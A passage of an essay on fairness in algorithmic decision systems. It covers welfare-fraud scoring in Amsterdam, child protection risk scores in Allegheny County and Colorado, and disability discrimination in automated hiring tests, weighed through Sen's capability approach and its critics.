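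Amsterdam already takes some related measures on a smaller scale. It developed a way to automatically pay a fixed sum to certain welfare recipients who miss out on national allowances because of a fault in the system. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to identify requests for local tax relief that qualify, though this helps only people who have already applied. Another tool retrieves recipients' income data so that they no longer have to fill in a paper declaration, which the Algorithm Register describes as error-prone and stressful. Weerts suggests putting more effort into this kind of prevention, since a fraud model is expensive to build and maintain properly.

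None of this would replace checks on applications. A city spokesperson said that national law requires municipalities to punish people who break the rules, and someone will still have to decide whom to investigate. De Zwart's proposal is stronger as an argument about what to build first than as an argument for ending those checks.

### Poverty and discrimination law

The proposal also draws attention to the difference in treatment between poor and richer residents, which Smart Check's tests could not measure. The city compared Dutch applicants with non-Dutch ones and men with women, but everyone in the data had applied for welfare, so nearly all of them had little money. A model can spread needless investigations evenly among poor people while richer residents face nothing similar.

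The law mostly allows this. In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Hacker & Borgesius on Automated Poverty* (2026), Philipp Hacker and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that many anti-discrimination statutes cover grounds such as ethnicity, gender, religion, disability and age, but most do not cover poverty or socio-economic status. They ask whether European Union law should add it. One of their examples is a state that uses automated systems to look for welfare fraud by poor people but not tax avoidance by rich people. They set out arguments on both sides and give an example of how a ban with exceptions could work.

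Such a ban would need exceptions. A welfare office has to consider applicants' income to decide who qualifies, and a bank has to consider whether an applicant can repay. Income also changes from year to year, which makes it harder to say who belongs to the protected group. A ban that allowed for all this might still let Smart Check use data on applicants' assets. But it could require a government to justify scoring everyone who applies for welfare when it does not score people who file tax returns, a question that cannot come up when welfare applicants are compared only with each other.

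## Child protection screening in Allegheny County: the people who use the score and the people scored

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score in August 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Researchers have since watched staff use it and compared their decisions with the scores, and others have asked parents what they think of such tools. Amsterdam's Smart Check never got past a pilot, so nobody learned how staff there would have worked with it over several years. Mistakes can also do more harm in child protection than in a welfare office. A child may be hurt again if the county ignores a report, while an investigation brings officials into a family's home and may eventually lead them to take the child away.

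### What a call screener sees

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe how county staff use a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone, such as a teacher or relative, phones a hotline, a call screener writes down the allegation, looks the family up in public records and runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater predicted risk that the child will go into foster care within two years. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

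The call screener and the supervisor can both disagree with the score. But a score of 18 or more makes an investigation mandatory unless the supervisor completes an override process, which includes giving written reasons. The caseworker who then visits the family does not see the score.

The model uses hundreds of entries from government records, such as earlier reports about the family, criminal history and treatment for substance abuse. It uses very little information about the new allegation. In 2018 the developers added the allegation's broad category, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", because workers wanted the allegation to count toward the score.

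Foster care placement has the same weakness as a target variable as cost did in the hospital score. Officials and courts decide which children go into care. If they remove children from poor families more readily than children in equal danger from other families, a model that predicts removals accurately will overstate the danger in poor families.

### What staff did with the score

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied how much staff discretion affects racial disparities. They compared the county's decisions with what would have happened if it had investigated every child the tool labelled high risk. They repeated the analysis with better data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The new analysis covers 35,697 children reported between August 2016 and May 2018, and excludes reports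 that staff were required to investigate.

| | Black children | White children | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated before the county had the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Investigated by staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Labelled high risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Labelled mandatory (part of the high-risk group) | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Following the label would have produced a gap of 17.9 points, and staff kept it to 7.1. This is good evidence against letting the score decide by itself, though the county never proposed that. The first two rows suggest that the tool, as the county used it, hardly changed the gap, but before-and-after figures can't rule out that something else changed at the same time.

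The correction reversed another result. In the original data, decisions based on the score alone were accurate for 51.0% of children and staff decisions for 46.5%. In the new data the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, so the researchers no longer conclude which is more accurate. They also note that the comparison measures accuracy by the outcomes the tool predicts, which staff were not trying to predict.

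Which cutoff is more unequal depends on which of the last two rows of the table is used. The mandatory cutoff has the smaller gap in percentage points, but Black children are 56% more likely than white children to be above it, compared with 36% for the high-risk cutoff. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, prove that when an agency serves people strictly in order of rank, the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. They argue, from a mathematical model rather than a survey, that this can make people feel the inequality more strongly.

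It is also unclear what racial gap in investigations a just agency would have. The same investigation may protect a child and terrify the parents. Investigating fewer Black children would not be an improvement if more of them stayed in danger.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff tended to override these scores, and found no sign that staff followed the tool more readily for one race in a way that would add to past injustice.

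### Why staff disagree with it

Kawakami and colleagues visited the office twice to learn how staff use the tool. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. During the visits, they listened to 32 calls and watched staff use the tool for 21 recommendations or decisions.

Staff relied mostly on details that the model lacks. In one case the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but a screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. Staff learned to discount high scores in such cases.

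Staff knew much less about the model itself, because the county had told them little about it to stop them from adjusting their entries to get the score they wanted. Screeners tried to work out how it behaved by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. Some of their theories were wrong. For example, staff believed that receiving public benefits raised a family's score, although the model had stopped using welfare records in November 2018.

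An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory scores, and several workers felt pressure not to override them too often. Some said they had gone along with a score against their own judgement. When they sent feedback about a score that looked wrong, they usually got either no reply or an explanation of why the score was right. Workers thought they now disagreed with the tool less than they once had, partly because they had given up on changing it.

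This makes the racial disparity figures less reassuring. They end in 2018, about three years before the interviews. If staff have since become more reluctant to override the score, the county's decisions may have moved closer to the 17.9-point gap without any change in the model.

The disagreement was partly about what the tool predicts. Staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, and the tool predicts events over two years. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager who skips school and gets a high score because of the family's long history with public agencies. The score may predict foster care well, but it doesn't show whether the new report describes any danger.

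### What parents and workers asked for

Early research with families was more closely tied to the agencies. In 2019 Anna Brown and colleagues, including two of the Allegheny tool's developers, worked with a child welfare agency and asked families and workers about specific design choices. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms in the existing system because they distrusted the system itself, and the researchers recommended more transparency and better communication. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that Brown's participants also saw considerable benefit in some of the proposed uses.

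*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines whether agencies should use predictive models at all. The researchers worked independently of any agency and held seven online workshops with 35 people from around the United States, mostly Black or Latina women in New York or California. Fourteen were parents with experience of the system, twenty had worked or trained in child welfare, and some belonged to both groups. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would improve outcomes and 5 agreed.

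These figures are weak evidence of public opinion, because the researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and an organisation that trains parents as advocates. The participants' accounts are more informative. One mother said that officials had undressed her child and gone through her cabinets. Another had phoned a domestic violence hotline, and the call led to an investigation and the loss of her child. Parents feared that a model would bring more surveillance to poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and that they would have to fight a computer as well as an agency. Workers feared blame if they ignored a high score and a child died.

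Participants asked for many things, few of which a developer could provide by changing the model.

| Request | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Leave out postcodes and demographic data | Developers |
| Include which caseworker and services a family had | Developers, with the agency's data |
| Use the model to offer help, not to start investigations | The agency |
| Train and pay workers better, and give them fewer cases | The agency and whoever funds it |
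| Let elected representatives approve new uses of data | Local government |
| Change the laws that require teachers and others to report families | Legislators |
| Give money directly to families | Legislators |

Meeting even the first request would change less than it seems to, because other records contain much of the same information. But participants also objected on principle. One parent thought it unfair to count her neighbours' cases as evidence about her, however well they predicted her own.

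The third request could use the same model and scores. But several participants feared this would bring more families to the attention of investigators, since service providers often have to report suspected neglect. One parent said families therefore hide their struggles. A statistically perfect model could not fix this, because the risk comes from asking for help.

The model uses a family's past cases to assess the parents. One participant, who had spent 31 years in the system, suggested that the same cases could equally be used to evaluate the agency, because an agency that has opened six cases on a family has failed to help that family six times.

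Stapleton, Lee and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use predictive models in child protection. Most participants in their workshops opposed current models, but a few thought the tools could help while larger reforms were under way. Two wanted to abolish the child welfare system but keep the tools. The workshops are better evidence of what a good policy would have to address than of whether models make decisions worse.

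### An audit of the design

In 2023 the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, published an audit of the Allegheny tool, *The Devil is in the Details*. It argued that choices that look technical are in effect policy decisions. One was to give each household the score of its highest-scoring child. If three siblings score 9, 12 and 18, the household scores 18. Adding another child to the report can raise that score but cannot lower it unless the other children's scores change too. The auditors also questioned the use of criminal justice and behavioural health records, which parents can do little to change.

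The developers had made their own case for the tool in 2021, presenting it as a success for human-centred design and giving part of the credit to the agency's leadership, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*. The county had also obtained an ethical review before introducing the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards. Few public agencies do as much, but these steps do not settle who should make the policy decisions that the audit identified.

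Some of the industry accepts the need for outside scrutiny. *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, published by the technology vendor CAI, recommends making a civil rights review a standard part of introducing such tools, rather than a response to complaints.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of this research measured whether a score makes children safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested that in a large Colorado county with a similar tool by the same developers. The tool also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, but it doesn't use information about the new allegation. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided together. They did not have to consult the score, and no score made an investigation mandatory.

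The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Software randomly assigned each household to have its scores available or hidden, and kept that assignment if somebody reported the family again. Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records, which the agency did not control, to see what happened to the children.

Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence is slightly stronger for an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, where that probability is just under 5%.

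When the score was available, the teams investigated different families, but not more families overall or more with high scores. Among children they decided not to investigate, the harm index was lower with the score, although the result for this group alone was less certain. Among those they did investigate, caseworkers found injuries in about 11% with the score and 6% without it. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often when they had the score. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new, which would explain how a score can improve decisions that don't follow it.

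The results on disparities are much weaker. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result that came from a software error. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate Black children with below-average predicted risk than other children at similar risk, while with it, they investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so one child could change a rate by four percentage points.

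Even so, this is the best evidence in the debate, because it compares similar children and measures something that matters to them. It also answers one of the parents' fears, since total investigations did not rise in the county Grimon and Mills studied, and did not noticeably rise in Allegheny either. But an investigation that frightened a child without injuring anybody would not appear in the hospital data, and Grimon and Mills did not measure how parents fared. They measured an important benefit but left out one of the main harms a welfare economist would count.

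The trial also gives Allegheny a reason to reconsider its mandatory threshold. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if high scores had forced an investigation, and concluded that workers who could use the score freely probably did better than they would have under that rule. The result may depend on the Colorado county's team discussions, which Allegheny's procedure does not require.

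### What studies of perceived fairness measure

The workshops and interviews belong to a large body of research on what people think of algorithms. In *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023) reviewed 200 papers, containing 283 studies, from CHI (the main conference on human-computer interaction) and FAccT (the main conference on algorithmic fairness). The search also included words such as "trust", so the sample covers more than fairness.

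The median study had 34 participants and lasted one day. Only 23 of the 283 studies took place mainly where people use a system, and none of these was in a FAccT paper. In 86 studies, the participants were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Most participants lived in the United States, and only 12% of the studies reported participants' race.

A single session can only show how someone reacts at the time to a decision about an imaginary applicant, so it can't capture a gradual change like the one in Allegheny, where workers apparently became less willing to disagree over the years. Crowdworkers who rate a child protection tool also aren't at risk of losing a child.

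The microlending charity Kiva offered a more realistic setting. Its website recommends borrowers around the world to people who want to lend them small sums. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine Kiva employees and asked them what would make the recommendations fair. The researchers sorted the answers using organisational justice, a theory first developed to study how employers treat their staff. It covers how outcomes are distributed, the procedure that leads to them, and whether an organisation treats and represents people with respect (interactional justice).

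Many of the Kiva employees' concerns were not about distribution. They worried that a lender might choose a borrower because of a clear photo of a smiling face, but they also thought that photos made borrowers seem human. One employee asked how far Kiva should "play God" by deciding which loans deserve attention. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the page, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls.

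Equal funding rates for men and women, or for different countries, would not answer any of these questions. No borrowers or lenders took part in the study, so it shows what employees believe is fair to other people. One of the employees' most popular indicators of fairness was how many lenders lend again. Repeat lending may well mean more loans for borrowers, but Kiva would want it whether or not its recommendations were fair.

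### Perceptions as evidence about justice

People can accept an unfair system or reject a fair one. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared five ways of explaining a decision. People's judgements of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the explanation. An agency could therefore get a high fairness rating by approving everyone it surveyed. People can also accept a system because they are resigned to it, as with the Allegheny workers who stopped sending feedback, or because they expect little, as Sen argues about people used to hardship.

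How much a perception counts as evidence depends on what it is about. A mother who describes what officials did in her home is a witness, and neither the model's developers nor the hospital records can replace her account. Anyone judging the harm of a needless investigation needs to hear it.

Researchers can, however, test predictions about how a tool will behave. One call screener thought that following the score would take at least 50% more caseworkers. By the corrected figures, it would have led to about 27% more investigations of Black and white children, so the screener was right to expect an increase but overestimated it. The staff's belief about welfare records was out of date. Their mistake is a good reason to tell them what the model uses, though not to call the score unfair.

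Parents who would reject even an accurate tool are making a claim about who should have power over their families. Amsterdam's Participation Council similarly objected to people being scored at all. Better results would not refute such an objection, because it is not a prediction. Others can disagree, for instance because children also need protection from their parents, but they have to answer with an argument about legitimate authority, which a satisfaction survey would not supply.

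Studies of people's perceptions miss some of those with the most at stake. In the Colorado county, families whom the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues excluded children under 18 and recruited few people who had grown up in foster care. Their workshops could therefore reveal a great deal about needless investigations but very little about children the agency failed to help.

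## Hiring tests and disabled applicants: the capability approach

Many employers and job websites send applicants an online test before speaking to them. Lundgard imagines a website that uses an algorithm to decide who gets such a test, under a fairness rule that gives each protected group its share. A blind applicant opens her test with a screen reader, a program that turns on-screen content into speech or braille. The test's designers didn't make it work with screen readers, so she can't answer the questions. The website has followed its fairness rule, but sending her more tests would not help.

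A test that works with a screen reader can still put blind applicants at a disadvantage. Lundgard notes that screen reader users can take in text faster than sighted readers but may need longer to navigate a web page. If the score depends on speed, it partly measures the page's design.

The number of tests each group receives is a measure of resources. The capability approach compares what people can do with their resources, and its supporters have used disability as a central example since Sen proposed it. Jobs are an important case. In the United States in 2018, 19% of disabled adults were employed, compared with 66% of other adults, partly because many disabled people are past retirement age.

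### A deaf employee's video interview

In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman, had worked five tax seasons for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. She had helped lead a team of about 400 people and earned a bonus every year. In 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit required her to do a video interview on HireVue's platform, where applicants record answers to prerecorded questions.

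D.K. asked for a person to type captions during the interview. The complaint says Intuit instead told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles, but she couldn't find that option when she started. She had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, especially with complicated words. Intuit turned her down. She later received an email advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening", a comment she called "deeply offensive" in a statement the ACLU of Oklahoma published.

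The complaint also argues that HireVue's software probably gave D.K. a lower score because she is deaf. According to the complaint, one program transcribes an applicant's speech, another interprets the transcript and a third scores the answers, so transcription errors affect both later stages. It cites a study in which speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. D.K. had already had this problem at Intuit, where software that checked whether staff kept to their phone scripts mistranscribed her speech and reported that she was departing from hers. Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to written chat.

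Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that the two agencies investigate first and can then try to arrange a settlement, and that D.K. may be able to sue if this fails. Neither agency appears to have published a finding so far.

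If HireVue is right, the argument about speech recognition fails, because no software scored the interview. D.K. inferred that software had scored it from the feedback email's return address and generic wording, which is weak evidence. The argument about captions doesn't depend on AI, because a person watching the recording would also have been judging answers to questions that D.K. may not have fully understood.

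Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of hiring software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. The case was still in court in June 2026 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In October, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job. Making the test more accessible would not answer this complaint, because an autistic applicant may already be able to operate it well. To answer it, an employer would have to show that the job requires reading faces.

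### What New York's bias audit calculates

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest selection rate, as in the 80% rule. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. They calculate the ratio by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio, unlike the 80% rule.

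Disability is not one of the categories. An employer has to tell applicants how to ask for an accommodation or another way of being assessed, but this law does not require it to offer either.

Few employers appear to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report may mean that the employer broke the law, used an exempt tool or had no such tool. The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

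Adding disability to the audit might not reveal that some applicants can't use the test. Suppose 900 applicants have no disability and 100 do, including five who are blind. The tool passes 360 of the 900, 38 of the 95 other disabled applicants, and none of the blind ones. The selection rates are 40% and 38%, so the impact ratio is 0.95, which is close to parity. A separate ratio for blind applicants would be zero, but an employer could easily dismiss a result based on five people as chance. Employers also often lack the data because, according to the ACLU, American law forbids them from asking applicants about disabilities before making a conditional offer.

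The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 sets a more useful standard. Employers must choose and run tests so that the results reflect an applicant's skills and not an impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired ability. A single applicant can bring a claim under this rule without group statistics. The ACLU relies on it in D.K.'s case. HR Dive reports that the EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on AI and discrimination, but the act still applies.

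The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires providers to follow EU accessibility rules. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

### Why Sen rejected both utility and resources

In his 1979 lecture, Sen objected to two ways of judging how well off a disabled person is, one of which was utility. A planner who equalizes utility will give a disabled person more income if the disability makes that person unhappy. Sen objected that a disabled person who isn't unhappy, perhaps because he is cheerful by nature or has never expected much, has no claim to help by this measure, even if he can't leave his house. Sen's point about people used to hardship extends this argument.

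A hiring website that surveyed its applicants could underestimate the harm of an unusable test. A blind applicant who has met dozens of unusable tests may be less upset by another than a sighted applicant is by a slow page. A social welfare function based on their answers would then treat the slow page as the greater loss. Welfare economists can partly avoid this by considering what people would want if they were well informed and had better options, but they then have to estimate those wants without relying on what people tell them.

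Sen also criticized John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls measures resources he calls primary goods, such as liberties and income, which anyone has reason to want whatever their other aims. He wanted a measure that people with different religions and ambitions could all accept, and that didn't require the state to judge whose life was going well. His difference principle applies maximin, the rule that puts the worst-off first, to income and wealth.

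Sen replied that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who needs a wheelchair can have the same income as her neighbour and still be less able to get to work. Rawls had assumed for simplicity that everyone's needs were within a normal range, and left disability for later. Lundgard reports that Rawls worried such hard cases could "distract our moral perception". Sen thought this overlooked differences nearly everybody has, since people's needs also vary with their health, climate, work and body size.

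Sen therefore proposed looking at both functionings and capabilities. Functionings are the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or having a job, and capabilities are a person's real freedom to achieve them. The difference matters because people make choices. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

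### Two applicants and one test

Sen also put the idea into mathematical form. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a version that adds a term for society. A person's freedom is the set

Q = { b : b = f(x; c, s) for some x in X and some f in F }.

Here b is a bundle of functionings, and x is a bundle of resources from X, the set of all resource bundles the person could get. Her own characteristics are c, and s stands for social conditions, such as laws and public transport. Each f is a way of using resources, and F is the set of all the ways open to her. Q therefore contains every bundle of functionings she could reach by choosing resources from X and a way of using them from F. She can't change c or s when she makes this choice.

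Two applicants receive the same invitation to an online test. One can see and has epilepsy, which she would prefer to keep private. The other is blind and would also prefer not to mention it. The test doesn't work with a screen reader, but the employer will provide a person to read out the questions if an applicant explains why she needs one. For simplicity, the example considers only two functionings: showing the employer one's skills and keeping medical information private.

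| What the applicant does | Applicant with epilepsy | Blind applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the test alone | Shows her skills, keeps her privacy | Can't show her skills, keeps her privacy |
| Explains her condition and gets a reader | Shows her skills, loses her privacy | Shows her skills, loses her privacy |
| Withdraws | Doesn't show her skills, keeps her privacy | Doesn't show her skills, keeps her privacy |

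The first applicant's set contains three different bundles. The blind applicant's contains two, and lacks the one both applicants want most. If both pass the test, the employer's records will show equal results, even though only the blind applicant had to give up her privacy.

Giving the blind applicant five more copies of the test would enlarge X but not Q, because she couldn't use them to reach any new bundle. If the designers fixed the test, she could reach the missing bundle. In other cases it may be better to change c, for instance by teaching someone to use a screen reader, or s, for instance with a law on accessible websites. London and Heidari say that choosing among these is always an ethical question. The formula can be used to identify the options, which an impact ratio can't, but not to choose between them.

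### Which capabilities matter

Q contains everything a person could do, including things nobody owes her. Martha Nussbaum, who did most to develop the approach alongside Sen, narrows it to ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks a just government must secure a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. Control over one's environment includes being able to look for work on an equal basis with others. Lundgard adds that unexplained rejections may harm practical reason, because people who don't know why they were turned down can't easily plan their next application.

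Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians should aim for a society in which people relate to each other as equals, without oppression or exclusion. She derives her list of capabilities from this aim, so people are entitled to those they need to be equal citizens and to take part in the economy, but not to every capability they might like, such as being good at cards.

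Anderson is particularly critical of theories that compensate people for bad luck in their bodies or talents. She imagines a government office writing to disabled people that it is sending them money because their lives are less worth living than other people's. An employer that kept its test that blind applicants can't use and sent them $500 each would be doing something similar. The applicants would have more resources, and might even prefer the money, but the employer would still be refusing to consider them.

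### Publicity and sensitivity

Lundgard compares measures of justice by two criteria, sensitivity and publicity. A measure is sensitive if it accounts for differences between people and their circumstances. It meets the publicity criterion if people can understand and check it.

| Measure | Can it be a single number? | Does it measure a means or an end? | Sensitive? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
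| Resources | Yes | Means | No | Yes |
| Typical measures in machine learning | Yes | Means | No | Yes |
| Welfare | Yes | End | Yes | No |
| Capabilities | No | End | Yes | Perhaps |

Calling machine learning measures public overstates how easily people can check them. Anyone can understand an impact ratio, but only someone with the employer's data can calculate it, and most of the employers that Wright and colleagues checked had published nothing. A capability is sometimes easier to check. For example, a blind person with a laptop can find out in ten minutes whether a test works with a screen reader.

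Lundgard adapts a five-step process for building a capability measure from work by Colleen Murphy and Paolo Gardoni.

1. Together with the people whom the system affects, choose the relevant capabilities.
2. Choose indicators for each one, such as ratings, counts or written testimony.
3. If useful, convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Combine them into an overall measure, for example by averaging.
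5. Redesign the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, then raise the minimum.

Lundgard suggests that for a hiring website, people might choose the capability to complete a test and the capability to contact a human recruiter. The indicator for the first would be whether people submit the test without reporting difficulties, and for the second, whether the site offers a way to contact a recruiter.

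The fourth step could undo much of what the first three achieve. If a blind applicant scores 0 on completing the test, 1 on reaching a recruiter and 1 on getting an explanation of the result, her average is 0.67. If the minimum average is 0.6, the website passes even though she can't take the test. Requiring a separate minimum for each capability, as Nussbaum does, would avoid this. Lundgard's process permits that because designers can leave the indicators uncombined.

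The suggested indicator for completing a test is also weak, because people often don't report difficulties and would then be counted as having had none. D.K. did ask for captions, but according to the complaint she was afraid to ask Intuit to waive the video interview in case it hurt her chances.

### What counts as a benefit

London and Heidari use the formal model to define when an AI system benefits someone. Their account covers anyone the system affects, including applicants who don't know software is filtering them. A system provides a weak benefit if it adds an option the person likes, however trivial, such as being able to start music by voice. It provides a meaningful benefit only if it improves her basic capabilities or helps with the plans that matter most to her. By this standard, software that fills in an application form is usually a minor convenience, but accurate captions in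 D.K.'s interview could have been a meaningful benefit.

They also set two conditions for any acceptable system. It must leave each person at least one way to live above the minimum for every basic capability. For each of the best lives open to her before, judged by her own considered values, it must also leave her one that is at least as good.

The second condition is hard to apply to hiring. If two people have built their plans around the same job, hiring either one takes away what may be the best life open to the other. Read literally, the condition could forbid the employer from hiring anyone. London and Heidari could reply that the loser never had the job within reach, only a chance of it. But the model does not represent chances, since a bundle is either in Q or not. Biased speech recognition might cut a deaf applicant's chance of a job from 30% to 10%, and nothing in the model would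 change.

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) focus on conversion factors, the conditions that determine what a person can do with a resource. These can be personal (such as being able to read), social (such as norms about who should work) or environmental (such as climate). A bicycle greatly extends what you can do in the Netherlands, but not in a desert. Ratti and Graves want auditors of an AI system to ask which conversion factors its users must have to benefit from it, and how the design accounts for them.

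Asking the first question about D.K.'s interview reveals several requirements. To benefit from the interview, an applicant needed to hear the questions or have accurate captions, and perhaps to speak in a way that software could transcribe. She also needed to know how to ask for help, because the invitation gave an address for technical support but none for accommodations. D.K. knew whom to ask because she already worked at Intuit, but a deaf applicant from outside might not have known.

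Ratti and Graves turn the questions into an internal audit with four steps. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the system. Software then searches the account for passages that bear on conversion factors. In-house ethicists or social scientists study the results, then meet the developers to discuss changes. In the paper's example, an imaginary company uses health records to choose diabetic patients for meal deliveries. An auditor might notice that the developers had assumed every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which would exclude many people without secure housing.

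The audit would work less well for assumptions that nobody wrote down. Developers who have never thought about screen readers won't mention them, so the software will have no passage to find. The auditors would have to notice the omission themselves, and none of the four steps includes patients or applicants who could point it out.

### Can anyone rank capabilities?

Critics of the capability approach often begin by objecting that it cannot rank every pair of options. Imagine that one hiring platform works for blind applicants but not deaf ones, another works for deaf applicants but not blind ones, and a third works for both. The third is clearly the best, but without weights for the two groups' capabilities, nobody can say which of the other two is worse. Rawls's difference principle requires identifying who is worst off, and the statistical methods used in machine learning also generally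 require a single number to optimise.

Sen answers that a partial ranking is often enough, because people can agree that something is unjust without agreeing on how to rank every alternative. This works well for the three platforms, since the ranking already identifies the one to build. It is less helpful to a company that can afford only one repair this year. Rawls's theory has a similar difficulty, because primary goods also include things that are hard to add up, such as liberties and income.

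*A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) proposes a way to quantify capabilities. In this model, a person's capabilities are actions that change the state of the world, and their value to her is the value of the best state she can reach. The gain from a new bus line is how much it raises that value. A town could in principle use such gains to choose between a bus line and a swimming pool, although it would still have to decide how to weigh one resident's gain against another's.

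Parikh's measure leaves out part of what Sen cared about. It counts only the best option, so taking away all the others doesn't change the total. By this measure, a person who fasts by choice would be no worse off if somebody locked away her food.

Parikh also points out that one person's new capability can harm somebody else, as when a burglar learns to pick locks. Hiring has a milder version of this problem, because when a company fixes its test, more people can compete for the same job and the other applicants' chances fall slightly. Few people would think those applicants have a right to the advantage a broken test gave them. But that judgement comes from a rule about fair competition, which a measure of capabilities does not provide.

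### Who writes the list, and what nobody can observe

Sen has always declined to give a fixed list of capabilities, and wants the people concerned to choose them through public discussion. Lundgard notes that people may undervalue capabilities they have never had, so the argument Sen uses against utility also applies to his own procedure. Blind applicants who are used to asking for help might not think to put privacy on the list. Companies can also stage a consultation and ignore the results. Nussbaum's list avoids both problems, but a philosopher's list has less authority over an employer than one its applicants and employees helped write.

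Another objection is that capabilities include things people could have done but didn't, which no record contains. An employer that sees an unfinished test can't tell whether the applicant was unable to finish it or had accepted another job. For this reason, researchers often measure functionings instead. For a hiring test, however, the employer can ask several people who use different screen readers to try it. It is much harder to find out whether an applicant had a real opportunity to get the job, because that also depends on the other applicants and on what the interviewers think of deaf people.

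### Pogge's defence of resources

Thomas Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, argues that a resource view can handle most of Sen's cases. Its supporters can object when a society designs its institutions around some people's needs and neglects others'. On this view, the blind applicant in Lundgard's example did not receive the same resource as the other applicants, because they could use the test they were given and she could not. Fairness therefore requires giving everyone a usable test, and one can reach that conclusion without measuring anyone's capabilities.

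Pogge also finds it unattractive that supporters of the capability approach have to rank people's natural endowments as better or worse to decide who should get extra help. On a resource view, a society can treat blind and sighted people as different without treating either as inferior. This objection is close to Anderson's complaint about compensation, although she supports the capability approach and he opposes it.

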